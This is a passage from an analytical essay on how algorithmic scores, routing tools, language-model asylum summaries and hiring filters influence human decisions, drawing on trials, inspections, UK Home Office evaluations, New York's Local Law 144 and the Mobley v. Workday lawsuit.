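Access to the scores did not change the overall share of families the teams investigated, which was about 30%, but it reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also lowered a combined index of six hospital measures linked to abuse and neglect by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

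The evidence that harm fell is encouraging but not overwhelming. The p-value of 0.046 is only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the way to combine them. They also found 60% fewer children in the worst 1% of the index, which is a much stronger result statistically, but they had not planned that test. However, hospital records don't depend on the social workers' judgement, so the teams could not have produced the improvement by recording cases differently.

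The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who later suffered harm and away from children in better health. They were not following the scores, since they investigated children with high scores no more often than before. The score summarised a family's history, which the teams would otherwise have spent time looking up. Notes from the meetings suggest that they paid more attention to how the new report differed from that history. The tool could not make this comparison because the new report was not among its inputs.

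This kind of influence is hard to detect. Suppose a family has a low score because its last contact with the agency was minor. The team sees the score, notices that a violent partner has since moved in, and sends an investigator. The score prompted the decision even though the decision contradicts it. An agreement rate would count the case as an override, and a rule like Colorado's presumption would not apply, because the decision is inconsistent with the score.

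Randomly withholding scores revealed the effect because Grimon and Mills compared the children's later injuries as well as the teams' decisions. But their estimate of its size may be wrong. The same social workers handled both groups, so if they learned from the scores to look for changed circumstances, children in the group without scores would have benefited too. The agency could also visit only a limited number of families, so if a team skipped one family because of its score, the investigator might have visited another whose score was hidden. A trial that assigned whole counties to use the tool or not would avoid both problems, but it would need many counties.

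### Why similar scores had different effects

The tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in Colorado came from the same body of work, used the same scale and drew on similar records. Investigations shifted towards families with high scores in Allegheny County but not in Colorado, even though the Colorado tool seems to have changed which children got help.

The mandatory label is the most obvious explanation. Workers in Allegheny County had to persuade a supervisor before rejecting a high score, so following it took less effort, whereas teams in Colorado could reject any score themselves. The number of people who discussed each case also differed, and Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it. But nobody has randomly varied the label or the team size, so we can't tell how much each mattered. Part of the difference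 may also come from study design, because the Pennsylvania study was not a randomised trial.

An agency can add a label or an approval rule after it buys a score, so the score's influence depends on the whole deployment, including the defaults, the staff and the other information they have. A provider could run a trial with its first customer, but the result would not apply to a second customer whose supervisors have to approve every departure from the score.

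An agency that has measured a tool's influence would also need to repeat the measurement when it changes these rules. It would need to test again even if the rules stay the same, because Kentucky's judges moved a long way back towards their old decisions while the law was still in place. An agency could detect such a drift by hiding the score in a small random share of cases, although detection would take longer than in a trial that hides half the scores.

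## Routing tools and machine summaries in immigration casework

The American trials could measure a score's influence because researchers hid the score from officials in some cases. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, doesn't appear to have published such a trial for the software it has used to sort visa applications, pick out people for immigration enforcement or summarise asylum interviews. It says all of this software supports officials, who make the decisions. Inspectors, campaigners and the ministry's evaluation provide some evidence of how the software affects officials' work.

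### The visa streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). An assistant entered each application, and the tool rated it using a series of yes/no questions. An officer then granted or refused the visa. Bolt (2017), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes how the rating affected the officer's work in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

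Each colour had its own benchmark for how many visitor visas a trained officer should decide in a day. The table shows the benchmarks at the Croydon office and its decisions in January and February 2017. The times per application assume a working day of 7.4 hours.

| Rating | Applications | Daily benchmark | Time per application | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | About 6 minutes | 3.64% |
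| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | About 13 minutes | 18.92% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | About 18 minutes | 51.41% |

An officer had about three times as long to find a problem with a red application as with a green one. Amber and red applications also got extra checks, such as a call to the applicant's employer. A call could settle a doubt in the applicant's favour, but it could also reveal an inconsistency that nobody would look for in a green application.

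Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones, but that doesn't measure the tool's influence. If the tool was any good at finding weak applications, officers would have refused more of the red ones even without seeing the colours. If green points to a grant and red to a refusal, officers' decisions matched those two ratings 82% of the time, but that doesn't measure influence either, for the same reason. Officers went against the rating more than 3,600 times in two months, so they didn't treat red as an automatic refusal.

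Bolt worried that the tool could still become a "de facto decision-making tool", especially for green applications. Officers might look for evidence that fitted the colour and give too little weight to the rest. The office's quality checks did little to prevent this, because they concentrated on decisions that departed from the rating. An officer could expect a manager to review the grant of a red application, but generally not a wrongful refusal. The guidance told officers to keep no copies of the documents when a green application led to a visa, so nobody could properly check those decisions later. When inspectors disputed some of the decisions they sampled, managers appeared to use the colour to justify the disputed decisions.

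One accident could have provided better evidence. Croydon staff recalled that temporarily deleting a single question had caused the tool to rate some normally green applications amber. The applicants were no different from those of the week before, so comparing refusal rates would have isolated the effect of the colour and the extra checks. Bolt mentions only the additional work the deletion caused.

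### A feedback loop in the ratings

The Home Office regularly updated the tool with intelligence, feedback from officers and data on immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, alleged that the department also kept a list of suspect nationalities. According to its barristers' account, Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), applicants of those nationalities got higher risk scores, and officials were more sceptical of their applications. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes the charity's claim that this created "a feedback loop", in which biased enforcement and visa statistics kept countries on the list.

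Suppose two countries each send 1,000 applicants, and 100 applications from each have a flaw that justifies refusal. The tool rates everyone from the first country red and everyone from the second green. Officers spend 18 minutes on each red file and find 90 of the 100 flaws, but they spend 6 minutes on each green file and find 30. The refusal rates are 9% and 3%, so if the Home Office uses refusals to update the tool, the first country looks three times as risky as the second, even though both sent the same number of flawed applications. Collecting more years of data this way would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

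Data on visa breaches could partly correct this. Officers in the example let in 70 people with flawed applications from the second country and only 10 from the first, so more visitors from the second might overstay. But the Home Office would learn about them only if it looked equally hard for overstayers from both countries, and the charity alleged that enforcement was biased too.

A more reliable correction is to give a random sample of green applications the full checks. Officers in the example would then find about 90 flaws per 1,000 in both groups, and the apparent difference would disappear. Canada similarly gives full human review to a percentage of the applications that its system has picked for a positive finding.

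A feedback loop also makes a tool's influence harder to measure. If the Home Office had hidden the colours on a random half of files in a trial, it could have measured their immediate effect on officers. The trial would have missed how earlier ratings had shaped officers' beliefs about a nationality, and how this year's refusals would affect next year's ratings.

### The legal challenge

JCWI, represented by the legal non-profit Foxglove, challenged the tool in court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that JCWI argued the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law. On 3 August 2020 the government wrote to Foxglove to say it would stop using the tool "pending a redesign". Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the decision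 took effect on 7 August, and that the Home Office said it had already been reviewing the tool.

The withdrawal came before any ruling, so no court decided whether the colours changed decisions or whether the loop existed. A discrimination claim may have been easier to bring than a claim that the colours influenced decisions, because the charity could point to the higher scores and extra scrutiny without proving how many refusals they caused.

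The Home Office continued to route applications. *An inspection of visit visa operations*, a later report by the borders inspectorate (ICIBI), describes an "interim workflow routing solution" in use by the winter of 2022–23. The inspectorate saw it as an attempt to balance the Equality Act with the pressures of a high-volume operation.

### Recommendations for immigration enforcement

The Home Office uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to suggest which people officials should consider next and for what action, so that they don't have to search for the next suitable record. The department told the ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, that IPIC's rules include or exclude records under certain conditions and then recommend what the next action to consider "could be". On this description, IPIC's function is fairly narrow.

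*Automating the hostile environment* draws on internal documents that Privacy International obtained after a year of requests. The training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens living in the UK. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

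Suppose an official gets 60 recommendations a day and must write an explanation, which takes four minutes, for each one they reject. Rejecting 15 adds an hour of work that accepting them would not, so an official who is behind on a target has a reason to accept the doubtful ones. In the data-labelling experiment, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, which suggests that some officials would accept them.

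The Home Office could fairly reply that it needs the explanations to improve the rules, and that an explanation for accepting a recommendation would mostly repeat the recommendation. But it could get much the same information by asking officials for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. Privacy International doesn't report how often officials accept recommendations, so the documents show that officials have an incentive to accept them, but not how many decisions that incentive changes.

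A low acceptance rate wouldn't show that IPIC has little influence either, because the tool also affects whose file an official opens. Suppose officials have time to examine 100 people out of 1,000. The tool picks the 100, and officials take action against 40 of them. They have rejected 60% of the recommendations, but if the tool had picked a different 100 people, most of those 40 would have faced no action. Privacy International notes that immigration records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or status, and such an error could lead the tool to recommend someone for enforcement.

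### The pilots of asylum summaries

An asylum claim depends heavily on an interview, and the transcript can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript for the official who decides the claim. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about the claimant's country by finding and summarising the Home Office's policy notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools between May and December 2024.

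| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Confidence in the output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |

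The confidence figures come from small surveys. Only 26 people answered the one on summaries, so the 23% is about six officials.

Before the officials in the pilot saw any summaries, specialists checked every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This sensibly protected claimants, but it meant the pilot couldn't show what officials do with a bad summary. The Home Office based its conclusion that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions on a pipeline with an extra layer of human checking.

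Its evidence on influence was also weak. Reviewers found a similar proportion of sound decisions in both groups, but two officials can reach opposite decisions on a borderline claim and both pass a quality review. In the Home Office's 11 interviews about over-reliance, nobody felt the summary had influenced their decisions. Officials can be poor judges of this, like the Wisconsin bail commissioner who thought he paid little attention to the flag for violent crime.

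The evaluation also states that a summary cannot influence a decision because it "does not replace any stage in the process". This infers the tool's influence from its function. The streaming tool didn't replace any stage of an officer's decision either, but it determined how much time the officer had.

The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but the pilot was too small for this to be reassuring. Even if it had compared all the cases, 334 in one group and 95 in the other, with a grant rate of about 50%, the groups' grant rates would have had to differ by more than about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. If the summaries had changed the outcome for 50 claimants in every 1,000, the pilot would probably have missed it. The Home Office also chose the offices by availability and doesn't report assigning officials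 to the groups at random. It acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test outcomes fully and recommends a larger evaluation after deployment.

### The tools in live use

All asylum caseworkers got the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that specialists checked 203 of the live summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first check. In a second check of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample. Both figures are above the pilot's 9%, though the reviewers may have used different standards.

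The live standard seems more lenient about omissions than the pilot's, under which missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting an overview of the case, or if it scores 2 or below for "consistency" (factual accuracy). Reviewers also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for a low relevance score. An accurate summary that omits a crucial fact might therefore pass, although a reviewer could still judge it not useful.

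Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. It bases this on about 70,000 cases over the four months, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed the number of summaries. A sample of 203 is big enough to show that the failure rate is probably well above zero, but too small to compare failure rates between nationalities or types of claim. Checking a sample also doesn't help claimants whose faulty summaries nobody checked.

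Other ways to find errors are weaker still. Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the real failure rate is similar to the sample's, officials either didn't notice most of the faulty summaries or didn't report them. Claimants could spot mistakes in their own stories, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI, and they can't see the summary. Illingworth points out that claimants can correct the record of the interview itself.

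The policy search tool gets less scrutiny. A minister confirmed in August that testing had stopped. According to an earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office logs and can audit every question officials ask the tool. Such a log would help an auditor find wrong answers, but it would not show questions that officials should have asked and didn't.

Outsiders have struggled to learn more. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the ministry could withhold information about the evaluation of its pilots. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing its topics for next year. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

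### How an omission could change a decision

The Home Office has not published a test of whether summaries change officials' decisions. A rough way to think about omissions is to multiply three shares:

share of decisions changed = share of summaries that omit an important fact × share of those cases in which the official doesn't pick up the fact from the transcript × share of the remaining cases in which the fact would have changed the decision

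If, for illustration, the shares were 10%, 30% and 50%, omissions would change 1.5% of decisions. The Home Office could estimate the first share from its relevance scores, but it has published nothing that would help estimate the other two.

Experiments with other tools suggest that the second share could be large. Students in the flight simulator and radiologists in the mammography pilot missed much more when a tool gave no alert than people working without the tool did, even though they could see the original evidence. But neither experiment involved a written summary, and an official who conducted the asylum interview might remember what the summary left out.

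The order and framing of a summary could matter even if it omits nothing important. A summary might open with two dates that don't match and mention the claimant's explanation six paragraphs later, or it might call the same mismatch "inconsistent" instead of "corrected later in the interview". The Home Office could test these effects safely with closed cases. It could give some officials only the transcript and others the same transcript with one of several summaries, such as a complete one, one that omits a key fact and one that puts the doubts first. It could then compare their decisions.

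### What the official saw, and for how long

The government argues that an official makes every decision. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, says in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* that officials can't use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence specific to the claimant. Quality checks assess whether they considered all the documents. The Home Office also told WIRED that officials cannot use the tools "in isolation".

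There is also a good argument for summaries. An official who reads 50 pages without help will also forget or overlook things, and a summary could leave more attention for the difficult parts, as the scores seem to have done for social workers in the Colorado child protection trial. Asylum decisions also had problems before every official had a summary. Tuckett (2026) found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the Home Office had missed its quality targets for over two years. A tool that changed some of those decisions might improve them.

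But the duty to read everything is hard to reconcile with how much time the tool saves. If 23 minutes is a 32% saving, officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That may be too strong, because a summary can also save time by helping an official navigate a case, and users described it as a refresher. However, the pilot's summaries gave no references to the transcript, so they didn't help anyone find a passage. Officials probably saved some of the 23 minutes by reading parts of the transcript faster or not at all.

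*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by critics of the tools, adds that officials don't have to check the AI's output against the source. An official can therefore read both the summary and the transcript, as the rules require, without comparing them. Asking whether the official considered the transcript is also a weak check, because an official who reads it quickly after the summary has still considered it.

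Officials' working conditions make them less likely to compare a summary carefully with the transcript. Tuckett describes managers who focus on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, as well as shortened training and high staff turnover. New officials may never have learned to work through a transcript without a summary, a concern also raised about new child protection workers in Pennsylvania.

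It isn't clear that the tools have made the whole process faster, either. Open Rights Group found that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Many other things could have caused this, so it doesn't refute the saving measured in the pilot, but it does mean that officials' total output can't confirm that saving.

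An official makes every decision, but that doesn't show how much a tool influences it. Visa officers also made every decision under the streaming tool, with about 6 minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. In October and November 2016, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes per decision. The Home Office said that some were working longer days and that other staff had helped.

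### Why summarising is the hardest case

Summarising an asylum interview takes more judgement than scanning or filing it. Anyone can check a scan against the original page, but a 50-page interview has no single correct two-page summary. The tool has to leave out most of what the claimant said, and whether a detail matters depends on the legal test for asylum, the country involved and the rest of the evidence. A legislator could easily overlook this difference, and Colorado's law excludes tools that solely summarise information for human review.

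Suppose a claimant gives the wrong date for an arrest on page 12 and corrects it on page 44. A summary that gives both dates without mentioning the correction could make her look dishonest. Each statement in the summary is accurate, so it might still score well for factual consistency, and the software has done what its specification describes. In its visa-file example, the European Commission wouldn't allow an exempt tool to hide a document or label it "less useful". Leaving a passage out of a summary comes close to doing both.

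The specification is also less informative than usual, because "summarise the interview" doesn't determine which facts the tool keeps. That depends on the model and on its prompt, the instructions that the Home Office gives it and has refused to disclose. Two tools with the same stated function could select different evidence, and changing one line of the prompt could alter thousands of summaries. A better model would probably make fewer factual errors, but its summaries would still have to omit parts of the interview.

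A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group in March 2026 suggests a narrower category. According to Electronic Immigration Network, it objects that both tools "create new text" instead of "simply indexing or organising the existing source information". An index that lists every topic in the interview in order, with page numbers, would be a better candidate for an exemption based on function. An inspector could check that it covers every page. Officials would still have to read the claimant's own words, which is a safeguard but means the index would save less time.

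## Filters and rankings in hiring

A hiring tool can leave out a whole application, much as an asylum summary can leave out part of a claimant's evidence. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a tool passes 50 of the applications to a recruiter. The recruiter reads those 50 carefully and freely chooses 5 people to interview, but never sees the other 950 applications.

### What the recruiter's choices leave out

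If passing an application counts as recommending it, the recruiter overrode the tool by rejecting 45 of the 50 applicants it passed, an override rate of 90%. The employer could cite that as evidence of independent judgement. But across all 1,000 applicants, the final decision matches the tool's output in 955 cases, so the override rate is only 4.5%. Neither figure measures the tool's influence, which depends on which 5 people the recruiter would have picked from the full 1,000 without the tool.

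If those 5 people are all among the 50, the tool only saved the recruiter some reading. If the tool selects on something unrelated to what the recruiter wants, each of them has a 5% chance of getting through, and there is a 77% chance that none does. The recruiter would then interview five other people without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

Even the changed-decision rate can mislead here. If the tool replaces all five interviewees, five people lose an interview and five others gain one, so it has changed 10 of 1,000 decisions, or 1%. The average effect is zero, because five people get an interview either way. A regulator that ignored anything below 2% would call this a narrow influence, although the tool changed the entire shortlist. For a filter, the share of the shortlist that the tool changed is a more useful measure.

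The employer could learn more by mixing 50 random applications from the 950 the tool screened out into the recruiter's pile, unmarked, and asking the recruiter which applicants are worth interviewing. If the recruiter picks one of the extra 50, the best estimate is that 19 of the 950 were worth interviewing. If the recruiter picks none, the 95% upper confidence limit is still about 55, so the employer would need to repeat this over many vacancies.

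A filter's influence can also benefit the employer. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs.

### A filter used by 156 employers

Outsiders rarely see whom a commercial filter screens out. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a model trained on current employees' results gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. It did not recommend applicants who scored below 0.5, as happened in 41.8% of applications.

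The records end with the recommendation, so they don't show what employers did next. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications and nobody could read them all. That is reasonable for applicant pools of this size, but some employers used the scores differently, such as by sorting applicants into five tiers. The researchers also cite earlier work on smaller pools, in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

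A recommendation didn't guarantee that anyone would read the application either. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average, which would leave about 1,400 for a typical position. Employers must have narrowed these down in some other way, and the data can't show how much of the final choice was due to pymetrics.

Among people in the data who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would predict if the recommendations were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. An employer that tested its own filter would miss this effect, because its records wouldn't show whether the same tool had also screened out its rejected applicants elsewhere. In a separate study, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and rejection by every company was about as common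 as chance would predict.

### How a place in the list affects attention

A ranking leaves every application available, but it can have the same effect as a filter. Suppose the recruiter reads down a ranked list of all 1,000 applicants until she finds five to interview. If one applicant in ten seems good enough, she will stop after about 50. The applicant in 400th place has no better chance of an interview than if the tool had removed the application.

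Even the candidates the recruiter does reach may not get equal treatment. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a screener who gets tired and makes more errors further down the list, so two similar candidates can get different evaluations. The result is theoretical and depends on the assumption of fatigue.

The best measurements of position effects come from outside recruitment. For *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) randomly shuffled some of the lists of recommended papers shown to users of two research services. If position made no difference, every place would get about the same share of clicks, but the top place got 53% more clicks than expected in one service and 87% more in the other. Clicking on a paper is a much smaller commitment than interviewing someone, so these figures may not apply to recruiters.

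*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a closer case, an online marketplace where customers look for professionals to hire. The company sometimes randomly swapped professionals' positions in the search results. Higher positions attracted more contacts, but position mattered less further down the list and made almost no difference between 11 and 19. The overall effect was much smaller than the company had estimated from its ordinary records, probably because the professionals ranked higher in those records were also better.

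An employer whose interviewees mostly come from the top of the list faces the same problem. It could measure how much the ranking matters by occasionally swapping two candidates and checking whether interviews depend on the candidate or on their position in the list. The marketplace found that its random exchanges had only a small effect on contacts and matches.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) draws on earlier work that measures a candidate's exposure, which falls with rank, rather than whether the candidate is selected. Laboratory studies can miss differences in exposure because they usually use short lists. The 1,079 participants in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) chose from lists of ten candidates on a single page because the researchers wanted them to look at everyone, but a recruiter with 1,000 applications doesn't have such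 a short list.

### Biased recommendations in a screening experiment

Employers can reply that a person still reviews the applications. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested whether human reviewers would correct a racially biased tool.

The study's 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had CVs of similar quality, so the researchers could attribute a consistent preference to race or to the tool. Because participants had to pick three people, they could not choose equal numbers from the two main groups.

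Participants first chose without AI, and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the preferences of real language models, or reversed them. In the severe version, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were:

| Tool's recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants' choices with a white majority |
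|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The researchers randomly assigned the direction of the bias, so the 81-point gap between the last two rows is strong evidence that the recommendations caused the choices. The results for low-status jobs were similar.

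The figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow a tool when one candidate is clearly better. When four people are about equally qualified, accepting a recommendation is a sensible way to break the tie. The participants were also not professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience were no better at resisting the bias. But many real shortlists contain several people of similar quality, and a tool's recommendation could easily decide between them.

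According to HR Dive, Wilson said people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious. But each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, with two names on it, and could hardly have recognised a pattern. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months has a better chance of noticing, but only if they can still see the rejected applications.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether an implicit association test could help. This timed sorting task, common in unconscious-bias training, measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it before screening CVs were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. The result also concerned stereotyped choices in general, so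 it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the tool.

Participants who called the tool's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by its bias. Severe bias changed their choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against those stereotypes.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers some hiring tools. Employers that use one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

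The law applies to software that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the output carries more weight than any other criterion
- the output overrules a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

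A tool that automatically drops 950 applicants should meet the first test, because the employer considered nothing else about them. A ranking can more easily fall outside the law. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the tool's score determined who was hired, but New York's definition would exclude it because it had a 20% weight and the interviews had 80%. A recruiter who reads from the top of a ranked list can also truthfully say that experience matters more to her than rank, even though she considers the experience of only the highly ranked applicants.

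Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and an employer that decides it isn't doesn't have to publish anything. But a provider that claims the EU exemption for a CV sorter must at least register the sorter.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might use one but give more weight to something else, or might be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, so anywhere from none to all of the other 373 employers could have been in breach. The researchers call this "null compliance".

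The audits that employers did publish may not be typical either. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because employers decide for themselves whether the audit law applies to them, and an employer with a worse result has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

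A good overall ratio can also hide problems in individual jobs. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had a significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. They point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers for an audit.

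These ratios describe what the tool recommended, not what it changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, concludes that the tools increase racial bias. But the data include no employers without the tool, so they can't show whether such employers would have treated applicants more equally. The city's law applies only to tools with enough influence, but the audit it requires doesn't measure that influence.

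Enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

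The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Complaints are unlikely to solve this problem because applicants who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain about it. More thorough reviews of employers' websites would help only partly, since even the comptroller's 17 cases were only "potential" breaches. To confirm a breach, the agency would need to know how much weight recruiters gave the tool's output.

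### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that applicants and city inspectors never see. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminated against him by race, age and disability.

Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to proceed in July 2024. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated traditional hiring functions to the software, and that it was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

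Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age and exclude those above a cut-off. Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software only did something similar, even though such a spreadsheet would completely determine who got an interview. The test therefore depends partly on who chose the criteria, and the vendor of a very influential tool could still avoid liability under this theory.

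In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which allows people with similar claims to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The employer must have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

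Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" result could count as denying a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself.

She also held that the court could examine the AI's effect on older applicants collectively, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the results. To seek an order stopping the practice, applicants need only show that the AI put them at an unfair disadvantage and that they intend to apply again, not that they would otherwise have got a job. Mobley could therefore win part of the case without anyone measuring how many hiring decisions the software changed, though a claim for damages may depend more on what would have happened to each applicant.

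In June 2026 the court refused another request to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs have since asked to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*).

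Workday says it is a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses whether to turn on the AI features and how to configure them. Workday argues that a court could therefore judge only job by job whether it acted as an agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people in the collective.

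These objections are serious because the software's influence probably varies between employers. One may ignore the match results, while another may interview only people with a "strong" match. But knowing that employers make the final decision isn't enough to determine how much the software influenced them.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This similarity weakens any argument that a long list of rejections proves the AI caused them, but it is poor evidence that the AI had no influence. If an employer interviews 5 of 1,000 applicants with or without a filter, 995 will get a rejection or silence either way. A filter mainly changes which 5 get interviews, and the plaintiffs' outcomes can't show that change.

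### What discovery could reveal

Discovery, in which each side must disclose evidence, could provide better data. In 2025 Lin ordered Workday to produce a list of customers that had enabled AI features, HR Dive reports. Workday confirmed that it can retrieve an applicant's match result with the customer's consent, and its contracts let it access applicants' data under a court order. Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years.

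The evidence still has large gaps. According to Workday's filings, the data produced in discovery contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Combining match results with applicants' ages could show whether the software rated older applicants lower. To show whether those ratings changed decisions, the plaintiffs would also need to know what recruiters did with each application.

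Useful records would include which applications recruiters opened and when. They would be most informative if the employer switched the feature on partway through the period, because an expert could run the same model on the earlier applications. Suppose recruiters used to open half of the applications that would have been rated "low", and opened only 10% of low-rated applications once they could see the ratings. That would be good evidence that the ratings influenced them, provided the jobs and the number of applicants had stayed much the same.

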